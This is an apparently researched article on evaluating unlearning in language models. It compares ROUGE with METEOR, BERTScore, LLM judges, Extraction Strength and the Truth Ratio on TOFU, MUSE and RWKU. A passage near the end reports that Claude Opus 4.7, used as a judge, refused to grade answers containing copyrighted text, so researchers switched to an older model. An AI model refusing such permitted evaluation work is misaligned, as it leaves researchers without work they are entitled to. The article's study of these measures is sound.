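| Llama-2-7B, retain model | 20 | 0.40 | Ji and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, retain model | 20 | 0.41 | Yuan and colleagues |
| OLMo-2-7B, retain model | 20 | 0.37 | Rezaei and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retain model | 20 | 0.39 | Rezaei and colleagues |
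| Llama-3.2-1B, retain model | 2 | 0.40 | Rezaei and colleagues |

One of Yuan and colleagues' examples shows where this overlap comes from. When asked what the parents of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa do, their retain model replied that the father was a makeup artist and the mother a research scientist. In the reference, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. Both jobs are wrong, but the two texts share "Hsiao Yun-Hwa father a and her mother". That is 8 of the reference's 21 tokens, which gives a recall of 0.38. The name was already in the question, and any answer is likely to mention a father and a mother in that order.

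The score of a retain model is therefore the floor for Forget ROUGE, and the useful range on TOFU runs from about 0.98 down to about 0.40. To see how much of the effect of training a method has undone, one can compare its score with both ends:

share of the gap closed = (score before − score after) / (score before − retain model's score)

If the retain model scores 0.40, a method that lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.69 has cut it by 30% but closed half of the gap to the retain model. If the fraction of the gap closed is above 1, the score has fallen below the retain model's.

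The floor is different on other tests. On MUSE's Harry Potter data, Choi and colleagues report that the retrained model scored 28.9 out of 100 on knowledge questions, about twice its recitation score of 14.3. Its knowledge score may be higher partly because a model can learn about Harry Potter from many other texts.

Reaching the floor doesn't prove success either, because Forget ROUGE is an average. A model that still recites the reference for 40% of the questions and produces unrelated gibberish for the rest would average 0.40, the same as a retain model that gives wrong but sensible answers to nearly every question.

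In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared unlearned models with retain models more directly. They sampled 100 answers to each question from both models and measured the probability each model assigned to the other's answers. Many methods that did well on the usual scores left the model further from the retain model than it had been before unlearning.

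Cho and colleagues also describe a case in which ROUGE would have correctly shown that a model had not forgotten. They used gradient ascent (the training procedure in reverse) to remove two authors from a Llama model. Forget Quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to a retain model, improved from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, which still fails the usual threshold of 0.05 but looks like great progress. But in the answers they print, the model repeated the original text word for word, so its ROUGE-L on them was 1.

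### Scores below the floor

Ji and colleagues report ROUGE-L on both the forget set and the retain set, which makes a very low score easier to interpret. The table gives their results for 20 forgotten authors, on a scale of 0 to 100. ULD, their method, trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set and subtracts that model's predictions from the original model's.

| Model | Forget set | Retain set | Model Utility (0 to 1) |
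|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 98.2 | 0.62 |
| Retain model | 39.8 | 98.2 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| NPO with extra training on the retain set | 25.7 | 41.1 | 0.53 |
| ULD | 42.6 | 85.9 | 0.62 |

Ji and colleagues interpreted the older methods' low forget scores as a sign that their answers were mostly nonsense. That explanation fits gradient ascent, which also destroyed the model's other abilities, better than it fits DPO (Direct Preference Optimization). DPO trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know", which also score close to zero.

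In one example, a model was trained to forget Isaac Newton with gradient ascent plus a term meant to protect other knowledge. Halfway through training, the model apologized and said it couldn't know such details about his birth. By the end, it replied "Sorry" and then kept repeating "Christmas". Newton was born on Christmas Day, so the gibberish contained part of the answer. The refusal has a ROUGE-L recall of 0 against the original model's sentence about Newton's birth, and the gibberish has a recall of about 0.07.

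The ULD model gave fluent replies, but one of them said that Newton had never existed, and a user might well prefer the refusal. Ji and colleagues call the model's outputs sensible, and ROUGE doesn't penalize a false statement like this one if it shares no words with the reference.

Gibberish could also earn full marks on the competition's completion test. The model that Xu and colleagues entered repeated "6 6 6" when asked for Lorette Fuchsia's email address, and again when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They suspect the model learned this as a shortcut during training, because much of the training data consisted of digits. On 50 general questions that resembled those in the forget set, its score fell from 0.88 to 0.35.

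In the *ReLearn* experiments, GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers from 1 to 5. On TOFU, every version of gradient ascent had a Forget ROUGE of 0.00 and a fluency of about 1. The study's own method had a Forget ROUGE of 0.29 and a fluency of 4.8, close to the original model's 4.9.

Some recent papers, including *EvoMU* (2026) and *GROM* (2026), still treat a ROUGE score of zero as the goal. *GROM*'s forgetting score includes one minus ROUGE-L, so a retain model with a ROUGE-L of 0.40 would get 0.60 on that part, and a model that only repeated "6" would get close to 1.

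Choi and colleagues tuned the methods they compared on TOFU to a Forget ROUGE of 0.03 or less where they could. Comparing methods at equal forgetting is sensible, because otherwise a method could look useful just by forgetting less, but this target is far below the score of a model that never trained on the forgotten data. They removed two authors from Llama-3.2-1B, for which Rezaei and colleagues' retain model scored 0.40. On MUSE's knowledge questions, Choi and colleagues' own method scored 0.8, against 28.9 for the retrained model.

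The researchers have some evidence for a strict limit. A method called BLUR scored 0.28, well below 0.40, yet they excluded it for insufficient forgetting. A GPT model rated 36% of BLUR's answers about the forgotten authors as agreeing with the reference. BLUR was probably still giving some true answers, which were hidden in the average by its low scores on the others. The 36% therefore supports excluding BLUR in a way that the 0.28 alone doesn't. A retain model also gets some answers right by luck, so the 36% would be more informative if compared with a retain model's rate.

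### Refusals

Some refusals score well above zero. *REDaCT* (2026), which tests unlearning in models that write out their reasoning, found that refusals score 0.20 to 0.40 if they repeat the name in the question. One of its examples is a refusal to explain how Jad Ambrose Al-Shamary's parents influenced his writing. The refusal reveals no information, but it shares the name and some phrasing with the reference.

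For four of the 400 forget-set questions, the reference answer states that no definite information is available. A model that says it has no information about the subject then scores close to 1, as if it had forgotten nothing. Four questions can't change the average much, but they could mislead someone who reads individual scores.

Yuan and colleagues argue that an unlearned model should avoid the subject or openly show ignorance rather than imitate a retain model. GPT-4o judged 74% of their retain model's answers about the forgotten authors to be hallucinations, such as the makeup artist. If a real person had asked for their data to be removed, a model that behaved this way would invent facts about them. Other people might believe and repeat those facts, and the person might have to publish the truth to correct them. The person also couldn't tell whether a false answer came from the unlearning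 or from the model's ordinary tendency to make things up.

For a company that has to keep private details out of its chatbot's replies, this is a strong argument. A low Forget ROUGE is then a reasonable target, as long as someone checks that the replies are refusals and not gibberish. Rezaei and colleagues object that refusing may itself reveal that a person is in the forget set. If a chatbot guesses about most unknown people but declines to discuss one, an outsider can infer that someone asked for that person's information to be removed. In their tests, RMU often refused and had the lowest Forget ROUGE, 0.14, but GPT-4o matched only 8% of its answers to the retain model's.

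Training a model to refuse questions about some authors can also make it refuse questions about others. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with ten forgotten authors, DPO with extra training on the retain set had a Forget ROUGE of 0.001, but it scored only 0.006 on the authors it was supposed to remember because it had learned to refuse nearly every question about TOFU's authors. The team's own refusal method, IDK+AP, penalizes refusing questions about the retain set. It scored 0.76 there and had a Forget ROUGE of 0.03.

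A refusal shows little about what the model still knows. The table compares two of Yuan and colleagues' methods after each was used to remove 20 authors. IDK+AP trains the model to decline. ME+GD trains it to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set, which pushes its answers towards random text. The last column is the average probability the model gives each token of the true answer, given the question and the preceding tokens.

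| Method | Forget ROUGE | Average probability of the true answer's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| IDK+AP (refusals) | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| ME+GD (even probabilities) | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The two methods have the same Forget ROUGE, but the refusing model still predicts the true answer well once the answer has begun. Some of its 0.70 score comes from words any model could guess, such as the author's name, which appears in the question, so the score isn't a direct measure of knowledge. But it suggests that someone who got the model past its opening refusal might recover much of the text.

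### One answer to one phrasing

A forget ROUGE score is normally based on one greedy answer to one wording of each question. If the answer contains a hard-to-guess fact that the question didn't supply, the model almost certainly has that fact. If the fact is missing, we know only that the model's greedy answer to that wording didn't include it.

Other replies may include it. Suppose that a model reveals a phone number in 5% of its replies when it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. If p is the chance that one random reply contains the fact, the chance that at least one of n replies does is

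1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 50, this is 0.92. Anyone who asks the question 50 times will probably get the number.

The wording of the question also matters, as Maini and colleagues warned when they introduced TOFU. In *ReLearn*, Xu and colleagues account for this by training on several versions of each question, including some that ask for the fact in a different form, such as the parts of an email address instead of the whole.

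Choi and colleagues had a GPT model paraphrase TOFU's questions. With the original questions, a method called PDU had a Forget ROUGE of 0.17, and the GPT judge found that 8% of its answers agreed with the reference. With the paraphrased questions, these figures rose to 0.34 and 37%. Testing only the original wording would have missed most of the information the model could still give.

Paraphrasing the questions had the opposite effect on the original model, which had not unlearned anything. Its Forget ROUGE fell from 0.87 to 0.44, close to the floor for a model never trained on the authors, yet the judge still found the right answer in half of its replies. Part of the fall must therefore come from the model wording its answers differently when the question no longer matches its training data. The rest reflects a real loss of correct answers, since the judge had accepted 83% of its answers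 to the original questions.

Testing more phrasings strengthens the evidence but can't prove that the knowledge is gone. If a tester draws 30 phrasings at random from a large pool and none brings out the fact, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten phrasings in the pool would. With a single phrasing, the same calculation only rules out a rate above 95%. People who want the information don't choose their questions at random, and they need only one that works.

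## Other measures and how they compare with ROUGE

Asking a question in several wordings helps only if the tester can mark the answers correctly, and scoring by word overlap often gives wrong marks. Some researchers still compare two texts but count synonyms or words with similar meanings as matches. Others ask a language model to judge the answer, or ignore the written answer and look at the probabilities the tested model gives to the correct one.

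### Synonyms and similar meanings

Satanjeev Banerjee and Alon Lavie introduced METEOR in 2005 to score machine translations. It pairs identical words in the candidate and the reference, then words with the same stem, then words that WordNet, a dictionary database, lists as synonyms. From the number of pairs it calculates precision P and recall R, and combines them with far more weight on recall:

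F = 10 × P × R / (R + 9 × P)

A penalty then lowers the score if the matches are scattered. If m matched words form c unbroken runs, the final score is

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.5 × (c / m)³)

For the earlier reference "Her father worked as a doctor", the correct answer "Her dad was a physician" had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.33. METEOR also matches "doctor" with "physician", but not "father" with "dad", because WordNet has separate entries for the two. The three matched pairs give a recall of 0.5, a precision of 0.6 and a final score of 0.43. Synonym matching raises the correct answer's score, but the false answer "Her father worked as a baker" still scores almost twice as much, at 0.83.

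Comparing characters instead of words gives partial credit to different forms of the same word. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) test unlearning in 174 language-script combinations and use chrF++, a character-based score, to check what models still write about the retain set.

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't need a list of synonyms. A language model such as BERT turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words. Tokens with similar uses get similar embeddings. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For a reference with m tokens and a candidate with n tokens,

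recall = (sum over reference tokens of the highest similarity to any candidate token) / m

precision = (sum over candidate tokens of the highest similarity to any reference token) / n

If the similarity were 1 for identical words and 0 for all others, this would be ROUGE-1, apart from the rule about repeated words.

Giving credit for similar meanings raises the scores of correct paraphrases, but also of wrong answers of the right type. Suppose the answer about Carmen Montenegro says "Romance" instead of "Historical Fiction" and otherwise copies the reference. If the eight copied words have a similarity of 1, and "Historical" and "Fiction" each have a similarity of 0.6 to their closest match, recall is 0.92, compared with 0.80 for ROUGE-L. BERTScore and METEOR, like ROUGE, don't use the question.

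### Language models as judges

An LLM judge receives the question, the reference, the answer and written instructions. It can recognize a paraphrase and detect when a single wrong word changes the answer. Its output depends on the instructions, which differ across recent studies of unlearning.

*Unlearning That Lasts* uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge, yes or no, whether the model's reply is correct. A reply that refuses but still mentions the key name or date counts as correct, because it reveals the information. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses Claude Opus 4.7 to grade leakage as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (full), and to grade answers about the retain set for accuracy and fluency.

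Skow and colleagues split each reference into single facts, and a judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, labels each fact as fully, partly or not at all revealed in the answer. The judge also separately marks gibberish and answers in the wrong language, whereas forget ROUGE alone doesn't distinguish gibberish from a refusal.

### Measures based on the model's predictions

A judge evaluates only the text the model writes. Two measures in OpenUnlearning, the toolkit by Dorna and colleagues, instead test how well the model predicts the reference when given part of it. Both use the reference's n tokens, y₁ to yₙ.

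Exact Memorization applies the Memorization Accuracy of Jang and colleagues to an answer instead of a passage. It is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, given the question and all the true tokens so far:

EM = (number of correctly predicted tokens) / n

Extraction Strength measures how much of the reference a tester has to supply before the model can finish it word for word. If k is the smallest number of opening tokens after which greedy decoding reproduces all the rest,

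ES = 1 − k / n

A model that reproduces the whole reference from the question alone has k = 0 and an Extraction Strength of 1. Since k is the position of the model's last wrong prediction, Extraction Strength counts only the correct predictions after that point. Exact Memorization also counts the correct predictions before it, so Extraction Strength cannot exceed Exact Memorization.

The table shows both measures for the ten-word reference "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", counting each word as one token. The two unlearned models are invented.

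| Model | ROUGE-L recall of its answer | Exact Memorization | Extraction Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keeps the sentence but predicts "Romance" instead of "Historical" | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Replies "I don't know", but finishes the sentence correctly after "Carmen" | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The refusing model's ROUGE score suggests that it has forgotten everything, and Exact Memorization doesn't distinguish it from the model that has lost the genre. Extraction Strength does, because the refusing model needs only one word of prompting, while the other needs nine.

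Extraction Strength works here because the fact comes at the end of the sentence. If the reference were "Historical Fiction is the genre in which Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes", a model that had lost only the genre could get just the first word wrong and score 0.91, while a model that got the genre right but predicted "works" instead of "writes" would score 0.

Other measures use the probabilities a model assigns to answers. TOFU's Truth Ratio, for example, compares the probabilities of wrong answers with that of a paraphrased right answer. Dorna and colleagues change the formula to divide the right answer's probability by the sum of the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, so that a higher value means more knowledge.

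None of these measures avoids the problem of wording. Skow and colleagues had a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001, but it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955 when they asked the same question in the usual Hindi script.

### Sixty models with known training data

Comparing measures requires models that are known to have learned certain facts or not. Dorna and colleagues trained 60 versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Thirty had learned the facts behind TOFU's questions about 20 of its invented authors, and 30 had not.

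The models in each group were trained differently, so that a measure couldn't succeed by detecting a style of answer. Of the models with the knowledge, some had trained on TOFU's original answers, some on paraphrases and some on biographies containing the same facts. Of the models without it, some had trained only on the remaining authors, some also on wrong answers about the target authors and some also on biographies of random celebrities. Each of these six kinds of training was run with five learning rates and for two lengths of time.

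The faithfulness of a measure is its AUROC on these models, which is the share of pairs in which the model with the knowledge outscores the one without it. ROUGE's faithfulness was 0.79, so it ranked about 190 of the 900 pairs wrongly. Extraction Strength, at 0.92, ranked about 70 wrongly, and the Truth Ratio, at 0.95, about 45.

The training data may explain why ROUGE did worse. A model that has learned wrong answers in TOFU's style can still use most of the words in a reference answer, and a model that has learned the facts from a biography may phrase them differently from the reference.

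The paraphrase version of ROUGE, which counts overlap in the same way but on reworded test data, had a faithfulness of 0.89. Dorna and colleagues reword the questions because TOFU tests models on the same questions they were trained on, which can inflate scores. A version that starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is the answer:" had a faithfulness of 0.83.

### How scores respond when a model changes

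A measure can separate these 60 models and still miss knowledge that an unlearning method has hidden. Dorna and colleagues therefore took about 400 models produced by eight unlearning methods and changed them in two ways. Relearning trains the model on the forget set again for one pass. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. This adds no information but can bring back answers that seemed to be gone.

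After relearning, they compare how much the score rises in the unlearned model and in a retain model that is seeing the data for the first time:

R = (rise in the retain model's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score)

For quantization they compare the unlearned model with itself:

Q = (score before quantization) / (score after quantization)

R and Q each have a maximum of 1. With the paper's relearning labels, its printed formula for Q would be upside down, but the explanation makes clear that a rise in score after quantization counts against a measure. If a retain model's ROUGE rose from 0.40 to 0.52 after relearning and an unlearned model's rose from 0.38 to 0.63, R would be 0.12/0.25, or 0.48. The unlearned model's score would have risen about twice as much, which suggests that the model still held some of the knowledge when its ROUGE was low.

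Robustness is the harmonic mean of R and Q, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of robustness and faithfulness. The calculation leaves out models that lost more than 20% of their general ability and models that had not forgotten according to the measure itself.

| Measure | Faithfulness | Q (quantization) | R (relearning) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction Strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
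| Exact Memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE on paraphrased data | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the reference | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE after "Sure, here is the answer:" | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Four tests of whether a text was in the training data | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.40–0.59 | 0.61–0.71 |

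Quantization hardly affects ROUGE, but the measure does worse on relearning. Paraphrasing improves its faithfulness by 0.10 but slightly lowers its relearning score, so the overall score rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. Paraphrasing makes ROUGE better for identifying models that can give the facts, but it doesn't help identify models that could quickly recover them.

The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness. The probability of a paraphrased answer has the lowest faithfulness but almost perfect relearning robustness. Stability alone doesn't make a measure useful, since one that gave every model the same score would be perfectly stable. Someone who only wants to know whether a model has the knowledge now would choose the Truth Ratio over Extraction Strength, although the Truth Ratio has a lower overall score.

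Extraction Strength's lead over ROUGE is large, but smaller gaps may be due to chance. With 30 models in each group, a standard formula gives ROUGE's AUROC of 0.79 a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, and the 60 models are not independent, since many share training data. They are also all versions of one small model. TOFU's long, formulaic answers are the kind that ROUGE handles badly, so it might do better on short references like MUSE's. The comparison doesn't include an LLM judge, METEOR or BERTScore.

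The floor is still a problem when a more faithful measure replaces ROUGE. Dorna and colleagues combined the four best knowledge measures into a forgetting score between 0 and 1. The retain model scored 0.31, while GradDiff, which reverses training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set, scored 0.97. GradDiff came last of eight methods when the final ranking also counted similarity to a retain model on the training-data tests, but first when those tests were left out.

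### Six people and 360 answers

*Unlearning That Lasts* tests ROUGE-L and an LLM judge against human judgments. The questions come from a new dataset about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials, and the answers are usually a name, a date or a place. For example, one question is who was the first person executed in Salem, and the answer is Bridget Bishop. Six people reviewed 360 answers from a range of unlearned models. For each one, they saw the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and the LLM judge's verdict, and said whether the verdict was right.

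The study plots ROUGE-L's performance as a ROC curve, which shows the share of correct answers that pass each possible cut-off against the share of wrong answers that pass it. With a good measure, lowering the cut-off lets through nearly all the correct answers before it lets through many wrong ones. ROUGE-L's curve was poor, while the judge agreed almost perfectly with the human verdicts.

All six people gave the same verdict on 348 of the 360 answers (96.7%), and pairs of them agreed 97.8% of the time on average. These percentages measure agreement among the people, not the judge's accuracy. The people also saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have nudged them towards it. Hiding it would have made the test fairer, though with such short answers people probably wouldn't overlook many clear mistakes.

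The study also rescored methods on RWKU, a test of how well models can be made to forget famous people. It replaced ROUGE with the judge and asked each question in nine new wordings, with and without unrelated questions and answers before it. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails to answer correctly every time. The table gives the results for direct questions. JensUn, the study's own method, trains the model to reply "No idea", and rejection tuning also trains it to decline to answer.

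| Method | Forget ROUGE (0 to 100) | Facts revealed in at least one wording, according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.6 | 22.1% |
| JensUn | 1.8 | 6.1% |
| DPO | 19.6 | 42.0% |
| NPO | 22.3 | 50.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 34.6 | 68.7% |
| Rejection tuning | 46.3 | 74.8% |

The order is the same except that GradDiff and JensUn change places. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the only change is that DPO and NPO are no longer tied. The sizes of the gaps between methods matter more than the order. By ROUGE, GradDiff had forgotten about as much as JensUn, but the new test found more than three times as many facts in GradDiff as in JensUn.

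The study changed the scoring and the questions at the same time, so the judge isn't necessarily the reason. When the judge scored both versions, asking in several wordings instead of one raised the share of revealed facts by 6 to 28 points, depending on the unlearning method. Rewording could explain most of GradDiff's rise. The new evaluation also moved the study's own method into first place, so a comparison by other researchers would be useful.

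### Mistakes and refusals by the judge

A judge's results may depend on its instructions, and a company may replace the model behind it. *Unlearning That Lasts* checked both on its history questions. Rewriting the instructions twice and replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Flash changed the results by at most one percentage point. The original model's result, for example, went from 76% to 77% with the newer judge. This is reassuring for judging short factual answers, which leave little room for interpretation.

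The definition of leakage matters much more than the phrasing of the instructions. In one of the Llama experiments by Skow and colleagues, 26% of the answers revealed every fact in the reference, and 50% revealed at least part of one. A paper could report either figure as the leakage rate.

Skow and colleagues also compared their judge with a person who did not see its verdicts. The sample had 192 facts from answers about TOFU's forget set. Their judge and a second judge, GPT-5.4, had labeled half of the answers differently. The table gives raw agreement and Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance.

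| Decision | Same verdict as the person | κ | Judge's leakage rate compared with the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a fact is fully, partly or not revealed | 81.8% | 0.64 | – |
| Whether the answer fully reveals every fact | 94.7% | 0.86 | 4.1 points lower |
| Whether the answer reveals anything | 88.6% | 0.77 | 11.4 points lower |

The judge was reliable about full leakage, where its 4.1-point difference from the person's verdicts could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 9.9 points lower to 0.4 higher). It was less reliable about partial leakage, which it reported less often than the person did (the interval runs from 17.9 to 6.2 points lower). Underreporting is the more harmful error for unlearning because it makes a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. Only one person supplied the human verdicts, and the answers came from a smaller model than those in the main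 study, so the judge's error rates in the main study may differ.

Judges also sometimes fail to give a verdict. In the RWKU tests of *Unlearning That Lasts*, a little over 1% of requests got no reply or an answer other than yes or no, and the researchers dropped the affected questions.

Refusals are harder to deal with, and they don't arise with ROUGE, which can score any text. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to grade answers containing copyrighted text, so they used the older Opus 4.6 for that material. Their scores for copyrighted texts therefore come from a different judge than most of the others. The problem is likely to recur, because people want models to forget copyrighted, private and dangerous material, and companies train their models to be careful with that same material.

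### When overlap and judges agree

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report that their judge and the usual benchmark scores mostly rank methods the same way. They compared their own method with up to seven others in seven settings drawn from TOFU, MUSE and KnowUndo, a test about copyrighted and private information. Their method had the best combined score from the judge in six settings. In the seventh, MUSE's news articles, the method PDU came first by both the judge and the benchmark score.

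The benchmark scores mix ROUGE with other measures, so agreement with them doesn't by itself show that ROUGE is reliable. The same study's tests on the Harry Potter books, in which the researchers removed or changed one part of their method at a time, allow a more direct comparison. The table shows the judge's leakage grade beside MUSE's knowledge score on the forget set, which MUSE calculates by word overlap with short references.

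| Version of the method | Knowledge score (0 to 1) | Judge's leakage grade (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training on the retain set between steps | 0.072 | 0.10 |
| Complete method | 0.110 | 0.14 |
| No limit on how far each token is pushed towards randomness | 0.161 | 0.20 |
| Order of forgetting and retain training reversed | 0.372 | 0.99 |
| NPO in place of the method's own forgetting rule | 0.457 | 1.44 |

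The two columns rank the versions in the same order, and four other versions scored close to zero on both. This is good evidence that overlap can stand in for a judge when references are short, although each version ran only once.

The NPO version also recited the books almost perfectly, with a word-for-word score of 0.997. That score is part of the benchmark's harmonic mean and pulled it down to 0.009, while the judge's combined score was a middling 0.495, so the overlap-based result was the clearer sign of recitation.

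The benchmark score and the judge agree less when methods are close. On a larger model and the bigger TOFU forget sets, PDU scored slightly higher on the benchmark (0.857 against 0.836 for 20 authors), but the judge ranked the study's method first. The benchmark score also treats a ROUGE of zero as ideal, so for 20 authors on the smaller model, the study's method scored 0.80 and a model retrained without the data scored only 0.68.

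Extraction Strength and a judge can also agree. Skow and colleagues' method of choosing the languages used for unlearning lowered both Extraction Strength and the judge's rate of full leakage in three model families. The two measures agreed less consistently in comparisons between families. With other choices of languages, Llama had a lower average Extraction Strength than Qwen (0.216 against 0.243) but a slightly higher rate of full leakage (28.5% against 27.3%).

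### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on what the tester wants to know and how much access to the model the tester has.

| Question | Suitable measure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model reproduce a passage? | ROUGE-L on its continuation | The model's output |
| Does it give a name, date or number? | ROUGE or a text search with a short reference | The model's output |
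| Does a longer answer reveal a fact? | An LLM judge, with people checking a sample | The model's output |
| Does a refusal hide knowledge? | Extraction Strength | A way to supply the start of the reply |
| Does the model still favour the true answer? | Truth Ratio | The probabilities of chosen answers |
| Does it behave like a retain model? | Forget Quality | Those probabilities and a retain model |
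| Could the knowledge come back? | Any of these, before and after relearning or quantization | The model's weights |

Someone who can only use a chatbot over the internet is limited to measures computed from its output. Dorna and colleagues suggest keeping relearning and quantization for a final check before release, because an outside auditor may not have the weights and the extra training takes time and computing power.

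Testers without access to probabilities can also use multiple-choice questions, but a model can sometimes infer the answer without having learned it. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how a father influenced his daughter's work on leadership. Three of the options are that he discouraged her, that he had no influence and that he focused only on technical skills. A model with no information about the family could guess the correct answer, that he gave her practical examples of leadership.

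A retain model is the hardest requirement to meet, because a company able to train one would not need to unlearn. For cases where a company has trained an open model further on private data, Miao and colleagues propose using the original open model as a substitute. The original has never seen the forget set, but it hasn't seen the retain set either, so it would differ even from a perfectly unlearned model. They estimate that difference on questions that neither model has trained on, and allow for it when comparing the two models on the forget set.

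The comparison uses only the probabilities of core tokens, the few words that answer the question, such as "Historical Fiction" in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro. GPT-4o mini picks these out, and its choices were right 97% of the time in a manual check of 200 forget-set questions. Leaving out the rest of the sentence removes the template words that distort ROUGE. But the measure needs an earlier version of the model that never saw the data, so it can't be used on text from the original training run.
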